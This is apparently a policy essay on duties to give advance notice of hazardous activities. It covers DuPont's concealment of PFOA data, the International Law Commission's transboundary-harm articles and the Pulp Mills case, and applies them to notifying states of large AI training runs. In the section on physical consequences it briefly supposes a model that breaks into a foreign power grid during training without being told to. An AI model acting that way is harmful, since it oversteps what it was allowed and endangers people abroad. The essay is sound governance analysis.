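Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives must have thought the chance was that small, because DuPont paid only after a run of unlikely events. Bilott normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's staff wrote candid emails before they understood that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. And the residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay people $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced a study of some 65,000 people. If four such events were independent and each had even odds, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

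That argument is weaker than it seems, because it covers only the chance of DuPont being caught in this particular way. A journalist or a disgruntled employee, for instance, might have exposed it instead. The amnesty is better evidence, because it suggests that thousands of reports had gone unfiled without EPA noticing.

The papers also do not show that anyone at the meeting made this calculation. The memo recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was harmless, but it omitted key facts about the chemical. The study also quotes insiders who called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but it dates the phrase to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the quote is weak evidence of what the executives expected in 1984. The study therefore shows that silence and pollution could have been the profitable choice, but not that DuPont chose them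 for that reason.

### Reporting instead of cleaning up

The 19 percent applies to the incinerator, which DuPont could have installed without telling anyone. Reporting to EPA was a separate decision, and the same figures give a rough estimate of what reporting was worth.

The EPA settlement amounted to $2.3 million in 1984 money, even for a manager who was certain it would come. The business at risk was worth $1.1 billion, so if a report raised the chance of losing it by more than about 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss would have exceeded the settlement. Had EPA imposed the full $313 million fine in 2005, it would have amounted to $44 million in 1984 money, enough to outweigh a rise of 4 points. A fine of $25,000 a day comes to $9 million a year, less than a tenth of the profit that DuPont was protecting. A report might also have brought the residents' lawsuits forward by many years,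 which would have raised their cost in 1984 money.

EPA said in its complaint, as quoted by the environmental advocacy group EWG, that its work on the risk "might have been more expeditious" if DuPont had sent in the 1981 data at once. EPA's actions after 2001 suggest that this cautious wording was justified. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* lists the levels of PFOA above which DuPont had to provide clean water or treatment. The first, in 2002, was 150 parts per billion, 150 times DuPont's own old guideline. EPA cut it to 0.5 in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017. At the same pace, a report in 1981 might have given residents the 0.5 limit by about 1986, though EPA would have had fewer studies to work from.

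### Why damages, fines and reputation all failed

Damages failed to deter DuPont mainly because they came so late. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if every payment had come ten years sooner, polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of being caught was below 7.4 percent. If the payments had come twenty years sooner, that threshold would have been under 3 percent.

DuPont caused part of the delay. An in-house lawyer ran workshops on what employees should not write down about PFOA. In 1994 executives had to return numbered copies of a memo on its effects so that they could be shredded. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study exposure further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Ramakrishnan expects companies that fear liability to behave this way, and higher damages alone might have encouraged more of this behaviour.

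Fines failed because EPA couldn't punish DuPont for not reporting until someone else revealed what it had withheld, and EPA then settled for a small part of the penalty the law allowed. DuPont had also made its reports hard to piece together by using several names for PFOA, including C8 and FC-143. Once regulators were involved, it hired two former senior EPA officials to deal with them. A West Virginia official who signed an early agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont paid to carry it out.

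The executives had little to fear for their reputations. By 2003, when the national press took up the story, 19 of the 29 people on the 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the coverage for the executives who had sent or received the internal papers and found only one, the chief medical officer, whose department had wanted to stop production. Near the plant, where DuPont was the largest employer, the people who complained were the ones whose reputations suffered. Other people at their church shunned the Tennants.

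### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer also knows things its regulator can't easily find out, above all what its own tests show a model can do. If it hides a worrying result, outsiders may learn of it only through a lawsuit or from an employee, as they did with PFOA. A fine set without regard to the profits at stake would deter the developer of a model worth billions as little as it deterred DuPont from hiding what it knew while it profited from Teflon. DuPont's wealth didn't make it report either. In the earlier example, a developer that could pay for the whole harm would have given notice, but that assumed it would pay promptly.

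Hiding a large training run is harder than hiding a toxicity study, if only because the firm renting out the chips knows about it. 3M, DuPont's supplier, was in a similar position, and its report gave EPA an early chance to ask what DuPont knew.

The injuries may differ more. PFOA harmed people slowly, and the delay reduced what DuPont stood to lose by about nine-tenths. A cyberattack using an AI model could do its damage in a day. If the developer paid five years later, the same interest rate would reduce the developer's cost by only a little over a third. But PFOA stayed in people's blood, where scientists could measure it and link it to one plant. Victims of a cyberattack may have no comparable evidence linking it to a model. A developer might therefore face a claim much sooner than DuPont did, but be less likely to lose it.

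The duties also start at different points. Section 8(e) applies when a company finds something, so a company can avoid it by not looking, or by deciding that the risk it found isn't substantial. A duty to give notice of a training run applies when a company plans one, so it is harder to avoid in either of these ways, but the notice may contain little about danger. If DuPont had been required to announce in 1951 that it planned to use PFOA, it could truthfully have left out birth defects, because it learned of those thirty years later.

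## The international rules on notifying states about hazardous projects

DuPont's plant stood near the border between two American states, and one federal agency had authority on both sides. Nobody has that authority when the border is between two countries. A government that hosts a dangerous project can keep quiet about it, much as DuPont did, and people at risk across the border depend on what their own government can demand. The fullest set of rules for this situation is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The United Nations General Assembly set up the Commission, a group of legal experts, to develop and codify international law.

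The Commission wrote the Articles in the form of a treaty, but states never turned them into one. The General Assembly only "took note" of them. The International Law Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them, and Pemmaraju's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) mentions none.

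Some of the duties bind states anyway as customary international law, the rules that states consistently follow because they consider them obligatory. Pemmaraju writes that courts have confirmed several of these duties: due diligence, prior authorisation based on a risk assessment, and the duty to inform, consult and negotiate with the states at risk. He is partly assessing his own work, since he prepared the Commission's drafts on the topic as its special rapporteur. His list leaves out the six-month wait described below, so a government that ignored the wait could argue that it had broken no binding rule.

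### From the plan to the decision

The Articles apply to activities that carry a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences", which could include running a chemical plant on a river a few kilometres upstream of a border. The harm can be to people, property or the environment, and it is significant if it is more than detectable, even if it isn't serious. The Commission considers the probability and size of the harm together. A small chance of disaster or a large chance of moderate damage counts, but a very small chance of moderate damage does not. The test is what a properly informed observer would have known, so a government can't escape the rules by underestimating the danger. The Commission decided against listing hazardous activities, partly because new technology would soon make the list out of date.

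The company needs approval from the State of origin, which "shall require its prior authorization" for the plant. The same applies to existing plants and to major changes, such as extra production capacity or large-scale use of new technology.

The State of origin must have an assessment of the harm the plant could do abroad before it decides whether to authorize the plant. The company usually carries out the assessment, but the government is responsible for the conclusions. National law determines most of what the assessment must contain.

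If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, Article 8 requires the State of origin to give the affected State "timely notification of the risk and the assessment". It must also send the technical information behind the assessment, including the raw data and its own analysis, but it needn't produce anything new. It then can't decide on the plant until the affected State replies or six months have passed.

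Either government can ask for consultations, and the two must agree at the start on a reasonable time frame. They must seek a fair balance between their interests. The Articles list factors to consider, including the degree of risk, the importance of the plant, the cost of making it safer, whether the affected State would share that cost, and whether the company could build the plant elsewhere. If the talks fail, the State of origin may authorise the plant anyway, as long as it takes its neighbour's interests into account. The Commission explains that any other rule would in effect give the neighbour a veto.

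The company thus faces a requirement of approval from its own government, while the neighbour gets notice, a waiting period and a hearing.

### What an un-notified state can demand

If the State of origin has not told its neighbour about the plant, Article 11 lets the neighbour ask it to apply the notification rule. The neighbour must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the plant may cause it significant harm, and must document them. The State of origin can refuse, but it has to give documented reasons, and the neighbour can then insist on consultations. During the consultations, the neighbour can ask the State of origin to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, "to suspend the activity in question for a reasonable period".

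A government that doesn't notify its neighbour about a hazardous plant avoids delay and argument if the neighbour never finds out. If the neighbour does find out, the government has to consult it, as it would have had to anyway, and may have to suspend a plant that is already running. Stopping a working plant usually costs more than delaying an unbuilt one, so the threat of suspension acts a little like a penalty for failing to notify. But the threat depends on the neighbour finding out in time and documenting its case, and the two governments may disagree about whether a suspension is appropriate. If they can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand an impartial fact-finding commission, but they only have to consider its report in good faith.

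### The public and secret information

Article 13 requires states to inform members of the public who are likely to be affected, at home and abroad, about the plant, the risk and the possible harm, and to "ascertain their views". Governments may choose how to do this, for example through the press, local authorities or public hearings.

The State of origin may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. It must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. According to the Commission's commentary, it could still, for example, describe in general terms the risk and the type and extent of possible harm. The Commission calls this exception narrow, but the State of origin decides, at least at first, what is vital.

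### The earlier design, in which only losses counted

The International Law Commission took up the subject in 1978, and its first special rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, planned to enforce these duties very differently. His schematic outline, printed in the *Summary record of the 1735th meeting* (1982), already required a state to tell its neighbours about the harm it foresaw and the remedies it proposed. But failing to take any of the procedural steps "shall not in itself give rise to any right of action". An affected state could claim reparation only after loss or injury had occurred. The two governments would then negotiate the amount in light of their "shared expectations" and how reasonably each had behaved.

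His reason was that the activities in question were often lawful and useful, and almost any of them could create some risk abroad. He told the Commission that states made progress by accommodating each other's interests rather than by arguing over whether an activity was wrongful or legitimate.

Under the outline, a state that withheld information about an activity still put itself at a disadvantage. Its neighbour could then have "liberal recourse to inferences of fact" and to circumstantial evidence to show that the activity did or might cause loss. *First Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (Barboza, 1986) describes this as an adverse procedural consequence of failing to inform.

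Such a rule could matter a good deal if courts applied it to AI developers. In the earlier example, a developer that gives notice spends $50 million to do so and expects to pay $80 million in damages, for a total of $130 million. A developer that stays silent expects to pay $100 million, because victims have a 50 percent chance of making it pay. If the evidence rule raised that chance above 65 percent, staying silent would have a higher expected cost than giving notice. The rule would also counteract the worry that a notice mainly supplies evidence against the developer who files it. But it would have no effect where victims never suspect that an AI model was involved.

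### How the Commission changed its mind

Critics inside and outside the Commission objected to the clause denying a right of action, and Julio Barboza, who succeeded Quentin-Baxter in 1985, proposed deleting it. By Pemmaraju's account, Barboza still thought that an affected State should get redress only if the failure resulted in harm. In his 1986 report, citing earlier work by Quentin-Baxter, Barboza also warned that compensation should not "become a tariff for causing avoidable harm". A government that expects to pay only for losses can treat the payments as an ordinary expense, as DuPont could have.

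A draft in the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) fell between the two designs. It no longer denied a right of action. The State of origin had to notify its neighbours without delay and suggest a reasonable time for their reply, but no article barred it from authorising the project in the meantime. If consultations failed, it could go ahead "at its own risk". When the governments later negotiated compensation, they had to consider how far the State of origin had complied with its duties of prevention, so failing to notify could increase the amount it owed. A state that had not been notified could also claim a fair share of what it had spent on assessing the risk.

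The next year the Commission separated prevention from compensation, on which governments disagreed more. Most governments wanted the Commission to finish the work on compensation, but a few, including Japan and the United Kingdom, preferred to abandon it. The separation removed the basis of Quentin-Baxter's design, because its procedural duties affected only the later settlement of losses and would have no effect in a text that did not cover that settlement.

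By 2001 the Commission had added the six-month wait and the possibility of suspension. It had dropped the evidence rule and the claim for a share of assessment costs, both of which were small penalties for failing to notify. Under the final text, a government that fails to notify may be responsible for breaking an international obligation even if the project harms nobody, though the project itself remains lawful.

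The Articles set no fine or other fixed sanction for failing to notify. Pemmaraju recalls that some members and governments wanted precise duties backed by legal sanctions. Others thought that states often fail in these duties because they lack knowledge, technology or money, and that publicity and incentives would work better, with sanctions as a last resort. The consequences of a missed notice therefore depend on what a court might order. In the leading case, the court only declared that the state had broken its duty.

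### What the 2006 principles add

The Commission returned to compensation in 2006 with non-binding principles on the allocation of loss, which cover the same activities as the Articles. They recommend that every state ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims, including foreign ones. The company running the activity should normally be liable without proof of fault and should carry insurance or other financial security. If that doesn't cover the compensation, industry funds or the state should provide the rest.

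These measures would narrow the gap between the harm a company does and the damages it pays. In the earlier example, a developer able to pay for all the harm would give notice voluntarily. If it could pay only because it was insured, it would benefit from lower damages only through a lower premium, so the insurer would have to charge more to developers that didn't give notice. The principles don't attach any consequence to failing to give notice.

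### Three older duties to notify

The Commission drew on existing rules. Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, calls for "prior and timely notification". The 1991 Espoo Convention covers environmental impact assessment across borders, and the 1997 UN Watercourses Convention covers shared rivers and lakes.

| Rule | What calls for notice | Wait before going ahead | What an un-notified state can do |
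|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 19 (not binding) | Activities that may seriously affect the environment abroad | None fixed | Nothing specified |
| Espoo Convention | Listed activities likely to have a significant adverse impact abroad | A reasonable time for reply, set in the notice | Ask for information, then go to an inquiry commission |
| Watercourses Convention | Planned measures that may significantly harm other states on the same waters | Six months, which can become twelve | Demand consultations and a six-month pause |
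| 2001 Articles | Any activity with a risk of significant physical harm abroad | Up to six months | Demand consultations and, where appropriate, a suspension |

The Watercourses Convention also gives governments a reason to notify that is missing from the 2001 Articles, because giving notice can reduce the compensation they have to pay. If a notified state doesn't reply in time and later claims compensation, the notifying state may deduct certain costs it incurred because it took the silence as consent to proceed.

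The Espoo Convention's list includes thermal power stations but not computation. A large gas-fired station built near a border to supply an AI data centre could therefore require notice, even though the training run inside the data centre would not. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

### Whether the rules reach an AI training run

The duties fall on states, and a developer has no direct duty to a foreign government. If an American company planned a run in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the Emirates would be the State of origin, because territory is the main test. The United States would also have duties if it had jurisdiction over the run. The Emirati government would have to require authorisation and then notify other states. It can't do either unless it knows about the run, so the Articles depend on some national arrangement for developers to report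 to their governments.

In 1989 Barboza proposed that a state should have duties only if it knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. According to Pemmaraju, he did this to meet the concerns of developing countries after the gas disaster at Bhopal, where an American corporation had controlled the plant. He later proposed instead to presume that the state knew or could have known unless evidence showed otherwise, which did not meet those concerns. Under the final commentary, the duties apply where a state knew or should have known of the risk, and states are expected to take steps to identify risky activities. More is expected of rich states with highly developed administrations, and most of the countries where very large training runs take place fit that description.

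If the government does know, it faces a choice like the developer's. Its reasons for silence may be stronger, because by giving notice it would inform rival governments about a technology in which it wants to lead. Leaving 10,000 chips idle during the six-month delay would also cost between $66 million and $131 million, at the rental prices used earlier for the cost of training. A developer could avoid most of this cost by applying for authorisation while it waits for its chips to arrive.

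The limit to "physical consequences" is harder to overcome. The Commission introduced it mainly to exclude harm from monetary, economic and social policy, but the commentary also requires that the activity have a physical quality and that the harm flow from it. In the commentary's example, a stockpile of weapons falls within the Articles because the weapons might explode by accident, not because somebody might use them in a war.

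Foreign governments are not worried about the heat a training run gives off or the electricity it uses. If criminals used the finished model to shut down a hospital abroad, patients might die. Those deaths would be physical harm, but they would follow from a decision to use the model, much like the firing of the weapons. A model that broke into a foreign power grid during training, without anyone telling it to, would be more like the accidental explosion. Even then, a government could object that software does its damage through information and has no explosive properties. Job losses or a manipulated election would almost certainly fall outside the Articles.

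Pemmaraju is more hopeful about customary law than about the text of the Articles. He discusses work by the legal scholar Akiko Takano, who applies due diligence to cyberattacks, and he thinks states could gradually extend the duties to areas like this. But he accepts that risks without physical consequences or a traceable cause need separate treatment. A government asking for notice of a training run would therefore do better to rely on the general duty to prevent harm than on Article 8, although it would then lose the six-month wait.

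Another difficulty is that a widely used model could do harm anywhere, so the State of origin might owe notice to all 192 other members of the United Nations. The Commission expected most activities to concern a few states, and suggested that information affecting many could go through international organisations. The waiting periods could run at the same time, but each government could ask for its own consultations. Since rivals would be among the recipients, the State of origin would probably rely heavily on the exception for secrets and send little more than a general description of the risk, far less than the eight items Belfield wants developers to disclose.

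All of this depends on the State of origin finding a risk. The earlier example, with a 1 percent chance of $100 billion of harm, would fit the Articles' definition, which includes a low probability of disastrous harm. But the government that decides whether there is a risk must also wait and consult if it finds one. If it accepts the developer's assurance that the danger is negligible, it has no duty to notify. An affected State can argue that a properly informed observer would have disagreed, but there is no agreed method for measuring the chance of an AI disaster. The risk requirement has mattered in practice, as Pemmaraju reports. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Nicaragua had not been required to notify Costa Rica before dredging a river, because the dredging posed no risk of significant harm across the border.

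### The argument from precaution

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty to regulate AI that doesn't depend on the 2001 Articles. They start from the view that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally accept that the chance isn't zero. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. Druzin and his co-authors argue that this has become a general principle of international law and covers any existential risk to humanity. They also think the right to life in human rights law obliges states to take active steps against the threat. They consider existing laws inadequate, since even the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty doesn't specifically address extinction.

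International case law gives them some support. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that precaution is part of due diligence, and that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A government that ignored serious warnings about AI because they were unproven would be doing much the same.

But the chamber was advising on seabed mining, and "plausible indications" is a stricter test than a chance above zero, a standard that a great many technologies would meet. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precise content of the precautionary principle. The principle can also support opposite policies, since slowing AI might delay medical treatments that would save lives. The right to life is an awkward basis for duties towards people abroad, because human rights treaties mainly protect people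 within a state's territory or jurisdiction.

A more basic problem for advance notice is that a duty to regulate need not include a duty to tell anyone. A government could test every large model itself, impose strict conditions on developers and never inform another state. It might then have fully met its duty of precaution while leaving foreign hospitals and banks no time to prepare.

Sulyok's *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (2025) makes a comparable argument about technologies that would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. She maintains that the customary duty of prevention already limits what states may do with them, before any harm occurs and without a special treaty. Her case is stronger than the one for AI in that spraying particles into the stratosphere plainly has physical consequences. But she wrote in May 2025 that no court had yet found a breach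 of the forward-looking part of the duty without material harm. Courts have, however, found breaches of procedural duties, such as the duty to carry out an impact assessment, without proof of harm.

### Due diligence after the 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change that removes some of the obstacles. The Court held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate system, which nearly every state damages and every state depends on. It called the standard of due diligence stringent because the threat is serious. A state's obligations depend on its capabilities and the available science, and can include precaution, risk assessment, notification and consultation. The Court also said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by private companies.

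After this opinion, a government that hosts large training runs can't easily argue that it owes no country a duty because the danger threatens every country, or that private companies' conduct is not its concern. It still has good arguments. The opinion is not binding, and it concerns environmental harm from greenhouse gases, whose effects are physical. The Court could also rely on decades of climate assessments whose main conclusions governments had approved line by line, but governments have approved nothing comparable about the probability of an AI disaster.

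If courts extended the standard to AI, a government would first have to make reasonable efforts to find out which large training runs take place on its territory. It could fail in that duty by never requiring developers to report their runs, even if it concealed nothing from its neighbours.

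## The pulp mills case and the remedy for a missed notice

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, had to decide the remedy for a missed notice after Uruguay authorised two large pulp mills on its border with Argentina. In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina. Uruguay paid nothing and kept the one mill that its investors had finished.

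### The river treaty and its order of steps

The River Uruguay forms the border between the two countries. In 1975 they signed a treaty on its use, the Statute of the River Uruguay, and set up a joint commission to manage it. A government that plans works liable to affect navigation, the river's regime or its water quality has to take these steps:

1. It informs the commission, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause the other country significant damage.
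2. If the commission thinks it might, or can't agree, the government notifies the other country through the commission and supplies the technical data needed to judge the effects.
3. The other country has 180 days from receiving the full file to respond. If it raises no objection, the work can begin.
4. If it objects, it must give technical reasons and suggest changes. The two governments then have another 180 days to reach agreement.
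5. If they fail, either can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

The first four steps take up to 390 days, unless the commission allows more time. The treaty doesn't state whether a government may build while the two sides negotiate or while the Court considers the case.

### What Uruguay did

The Spanish company ENCE and the Finnish company Botnia each planned a mill near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos. Botnia called its mill Orion.

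| Event | ENCE mill | Orion mill |
|---|---|---|
| Company files environmental papers with Uruguay | 22 July 2002 | 31 March 2004 |
| Joint commission asks Uruguay for information | From 17 October 2002 | 16 November 2004 |
| Uruguay authorises the mill | 9 October 2003 | 14 February 2005 |
| Argentina receives the environmental file | 27 October and 7 November 2003 | August 2005 to January 2006 |
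| Uruguay allows site work | 28 November 2005 | 12 April 2005 |
| Outcome | ENCE gives up the site on 21 September 2006 | Mill starts operating on 9 November 2007 |

Before it authorised the mills, Uruguay sent the commission only one document, a public summary of ENCE's environmental assessment. It sent nothing about Orion.

One of Uruguay's several defences was that the companies had briefed the commission themselves, but the judges held that this couldn't replace a duty the treaty places on the government. By the same logic, a government would still owe notice of a training run that its neighbour had already read about in the press.

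Uruguay also relied on an understanding the two foreign ministers reached in March 2004. The judges replied that the understanding could have replaced the treaty's steps only if Uruguay had supplied the information it promised, which it never did. The two governments negotiated in a joint technical group from August 2005, but Uruguay had no right to build during those talks. By then it had allowed Botnia to clear the ground and build a port, and it later authorised a chimney and concrete foundations.

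### The refusals of interim orders

Argentina sued on 4 May 2006 and asked the Court for an interim order requiring Uruguay to suspend construction. Such orders bind the parties until the judgment, and the Court grants them only if there is an urgent need to prevent irreparable harm to the rights in dispute.

In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice refused on 13 July 2006, by 14 votes to 1, to order Uruguay to suspend construction of two mills. The judges were not convinced that a breach of the notice rules would be impossible to remedy later. Pollution wasn't imminent either, since neither mill was due to operate before August 2007. They warned that Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks" of continuing, and that construction could not create a fait accompli, because a court might still order the works modified or dismantled. Uruguay's lawyers had accepted that risk at the hearing.

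The warning had limited force. In *Double Interim Relief Denial in Argentina-Uruguay Pulp Mill Dispute*, Bekker (2007) pointed out that the Court had never ordered a state to dismantle an industrial project in a dispute between states. He also doubted that anyone would enforce such an order without the United Nations Security Council. Payne (2010) wrote in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* that it may be unrealistic to expect a state to demolish a major project after it has been built.

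Uruguay then asked the International Court of Justice to make Argentina remove the Argentine protesters who had blocked the bridge at Fray Bentos since 20 November 2006. The court refused this request too, by 14 votes to 1, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2007), dated 23 January. The judges reasoned that the blockade did not threaten Uruguay's claimed right to build the Orion mill, because construction was "well advanced" in spite of it. Argentina itself said that 70 percent of the planned construction was complete. Argentina had failed to get the work stopped because the mill was not yet close to polluting anything, and six months later most of it was built.

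### A declaration as the whole remedy

The judgment came on 20 April 2010, nearly four years after Argentina sued and more than two years after Orion opened. The judges found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to inform, notify and negotiate, and by 11 votes to 3 that it had not breached its substantive duties, such as preventing pollution. They held that declaring the procedural breach was "appropriate satisfaction" for Argentina.

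Satisfaction is one of three forms of reparation in international law. Restitution restores the situation that existed before the wrong, and compensation pays for the damage. Satisfaction is for injuries that money can't easily measure, such as disregard for a state's rights. It usually consists of an acknowledgement, an apology or, as here, a court's declaration that the other state acted unlawfully.

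Argentina sought restitution through the dismantling of the Orion mill. Uruguay argued that demolition would be grossly disproportionate to a procedural fault. The International Court of Justice refused Argentina's request on narrower grounds. It held that the treaty barred construction only until the negotiation period ended on 3 February 2006, by which time both governments had accepted that the talks had failed. After that date Uruguay could build "at its own risk". The evidence also didn't show that the mill had harmed the river in breach of the treaty. Uruguay had therefore started too early, but because it could lawfully have built and run the same mill later, the court didn't consider demolition an appropriate remedy.

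The judges rejected compensation for Argentina's tourism and farming for the same reasons. They saw no need to order Uruguay to end the breach, because it was already over. They also saw no need to make Uruguay guarantee that it wouldn't happen again, because they presume that states act in good faith.

Since 2006, Uruguay had carried the risk that it might have to change or remove the mill. That risk turned out to depend on whether the mill polluted the river, and the missed notice did not add to it.

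### The objections to separating procedure from substance

Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma agreed that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify, but thought the majority had given the breach too little weight. Their *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* (2010) argues that substantive duties about shared rivers are extremely general. It is hard to establish whether a state has used a river equitably or avoided significant harm. It is much easier to check whether the state followed the agreed procedure, so the judges would treat that as an essential indicator of whether it met its other duties. They add that proper notice could have led to a better site for the mills, and that without it Argentina faced a fait accompli. Both judges had voted in July 2006 against suspending the work.

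They also criticised the handling of the evidence. The majority expected Argentina to prove its claims of pollution, even though Argentina had been shut out of the planning. The majority also appointed no independent experts, although the Court's rules allowed it to. Quentin-Baxter's abandoned rule on evidence would have let Argentina rely on inferences from Uruguay's silence. It is unclear how much this would have helped, because by 2009 both sides had a lot of data from the working mill.

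Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, call the distinction between procedural and substantive duties artificial. Their best example is the environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects that a government needs before approving the project. Lawyers generally regard the assessment as procedural, yet the judges dealt with its content under the duty to prevent pollution. How a duty is classified affects the remedy. If failing to notify is a single act that ends when the talks end, a court has nothing left to stop, whereas a breach of a continuing duty could have led the court to order the mill closed until Uruguay complied.

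Maljean-Dubois and Richard suspect that the judges first decided to spare the largest foreign investment in Uruguay's history and then found reasons for doing so. They offer no direct evidence, and the judges' reasons have to be assessed on their merits either way.

### The case for the Court's approach

The treaty's wording supports the majority. As the International Court of Justice pointed out, nothing in it makes a missed notice an automatic breach of the duty to protect the river. Keeping the duties separate also protects the notice duty, because Uruguay couldn't excuse its silence by showing that the water was clean. Uruguay was in breach of that duty even over the ENCE mill, which was never built.

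The majority's position on demolition is also sound. Restitution should put the injured state where it would have been if the other state had obeyed the law. If Uruguay had given proper notice, Argentina would have had the file, time to study it and 180 days of talks. Uruguay could then have built the mill over Argentina's objection. An order to demolish it would have given Argentina a veto that, on the majority's reading, the treaty did not grant.

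This doesn't fully justify giving Argentina only a declaration. Argentina lost a chance to have the mill moved or redesigned, and the judges put no value on that chance. But the economic losses Argentina claimed were in tourism and farming. To recover money for the lost chance, it would have had to show what the talks would probably have changed, much as the hospital in the earlier example had to prove what a regulator would have done with a notice.

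### What later rulings require before notice is due

In 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court set out the order of steps under customary law. A state must first check whether its project risks significant harm across the border. If it does, the state must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult its neighbour where this is necessary to work out how to prevent or reduce the harm.

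Nicaragua's dredging did not pose enough risk to require an assessment. Costa Rica's road along the San Juan River did, but Costa Rica built it without one. The Court declared this a breach and again treated the declaration as satisfaction. It then saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua. A state that skips the assessment may therefore avoid a ruling on notice, though it will have breached the duty to assess.

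In 2022 the Court ruled on the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. Chile argued that a state must notify its neighbour of planned measures that might affect shared waters, even if they would do no harm. The Court held that customary law requires notice only when an activity poses a risk of significant harm, and that Bolivia's modest works posed no such risk.

The 1975 treaty is stricter than customary law, which leaves the first screening to the state that wants to build. Under the treaty, a joint commission screens each plan, and if the commission can't agree, that state must notify the other country.

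A contributor to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that the 2025 climate opinion could end the separation between procedure and substance. On this view, once a state's conduct falls short of due diligence, its procedural failure becomes part of the substantive breach, which might lead courts to order more than a declaration. The contributor also points out that the consultation model in the pulp mills case assumes a distinct activity, an identifiable affected state and harm close to the source. A training run clearly meets the first condition but may not meet the other two.

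### What silence cost Uruguay and its investors

The legal result seems to reward governments that build first. Uruguay let site work on the Orion mill begin almost ten months before the talks failed. It told the Court that the two mills would have an economic impact of more than $350 million a year, so starting early was valuable, and the legal consequence was only a declaration that Uruguay had breached its obligations.

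Uruguay and the investors suffered in other ways. Protesters blocked the border for much of the time between December 2005 and May 2006, and later began a new blockade. The Fray Bentos bridge normally carried 91 percent of Uruguay's exports to Argentina, and Uruguay predicted that the new blockade would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in trade and tourism. Argentina replied that trade and tourism had both grown in the first three quarters of 2006, and the Court did not decide the question.

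Payne reports that one lender withdrew after an Argentine campaign group complained that flaws in the projects breached voluntary banking standards. She attributes ENCE's departure to public pressure. ENCE and Botnia had suspended work at the request of Uruguay's president, though Botnia stopped for only ten days. According to Bekker, the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment, and a sister agency that insures investors examined Orion for 18 months before agreeing to support it.

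The missed notice probably didn't cause most of this damage. The protesters feared pollution and wanted no mill at all, and an earlier notice might only have let them organise sooner. The World Bank agencies were checking the mill's environmental effects, and in November 2006 they approved a $175 million loan and up to $350 million in guarantees while Argentina's suit over the missed notice was pending. The breach must have made Argentina angrier, but nobody can say how much of the damage it caused.

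The mill's lenders provided some of the outside scrutiny that advance notice is meant to bring. Payne credits the campaigners and the International Finance Corporation's rules with improving the mill's environmental controls. An AI developer that pays for a training run out of its own funds would not face this scrutiny from lenders.

Giving notice might have delayed the mill only briefly. If Uruguay had informed the commission on the day Botnia applied, and every step had taken its full time, the procedure would have ended on 25 April 2005, ten weeks after Uruguay actually authorised the mill. This estimate is optimistic, because the regulator had to ask Botnia for more information and the second time limit starts only when the file is complete. Uruguay also risked a much longer delay, because on Argentina's reading of the treaty, construction would have had to wait for the Court's ruling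 too. That might have taken years and ended the project. A government that feared this had a strong reason not to start the procedure.

By rejecting that reading, the Court also made giving notice less burdensome. A government bound by a treaty like this one now knows that notice may delay its project but won't give the neighbour a veto. This is the best argument that the judgment did less harm to incentives than its critics suppose. But a government that gives no notice still avoids the delay, and the prospect of being declared in breach years later gives it little reason to accept even a ten-week delay.

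The delay would matter more for a training run, and the courts would be slower relative to the project's pace. The Court took ten weeks to refuse Argentina's first request. In that time, 10,000 chips working at a third of full speed would be more than halfway through a run of 10^25 FLOP. An affected State could sue only if both governments had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, as Argentina and Uruguay had in their treaty. Deleting a model's parameters would be far easier than demolishing a mill, if nobody had copied them. But if the affected State had a right only to notice and talks, the reasoning in the pulp mills case would give the Court little basis for ordering deletion.

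## The United States from compulsory reports to voluntary review

Argentina had to sue another state over a missed notice, but a government can order companies on its own territory to file notice and prosecute those that refuse. The United States ordered AI developers to do so in January 2024, with a maximum fine of $10,000, and dropped the order a year later. Federal policy now relies on companies to offer their models for review before release. California and New York have passed laws with larger penalties, but a developer can comply with both without telling anyone that a training run is about to start.

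### What developers had to report under Executive Order 14110

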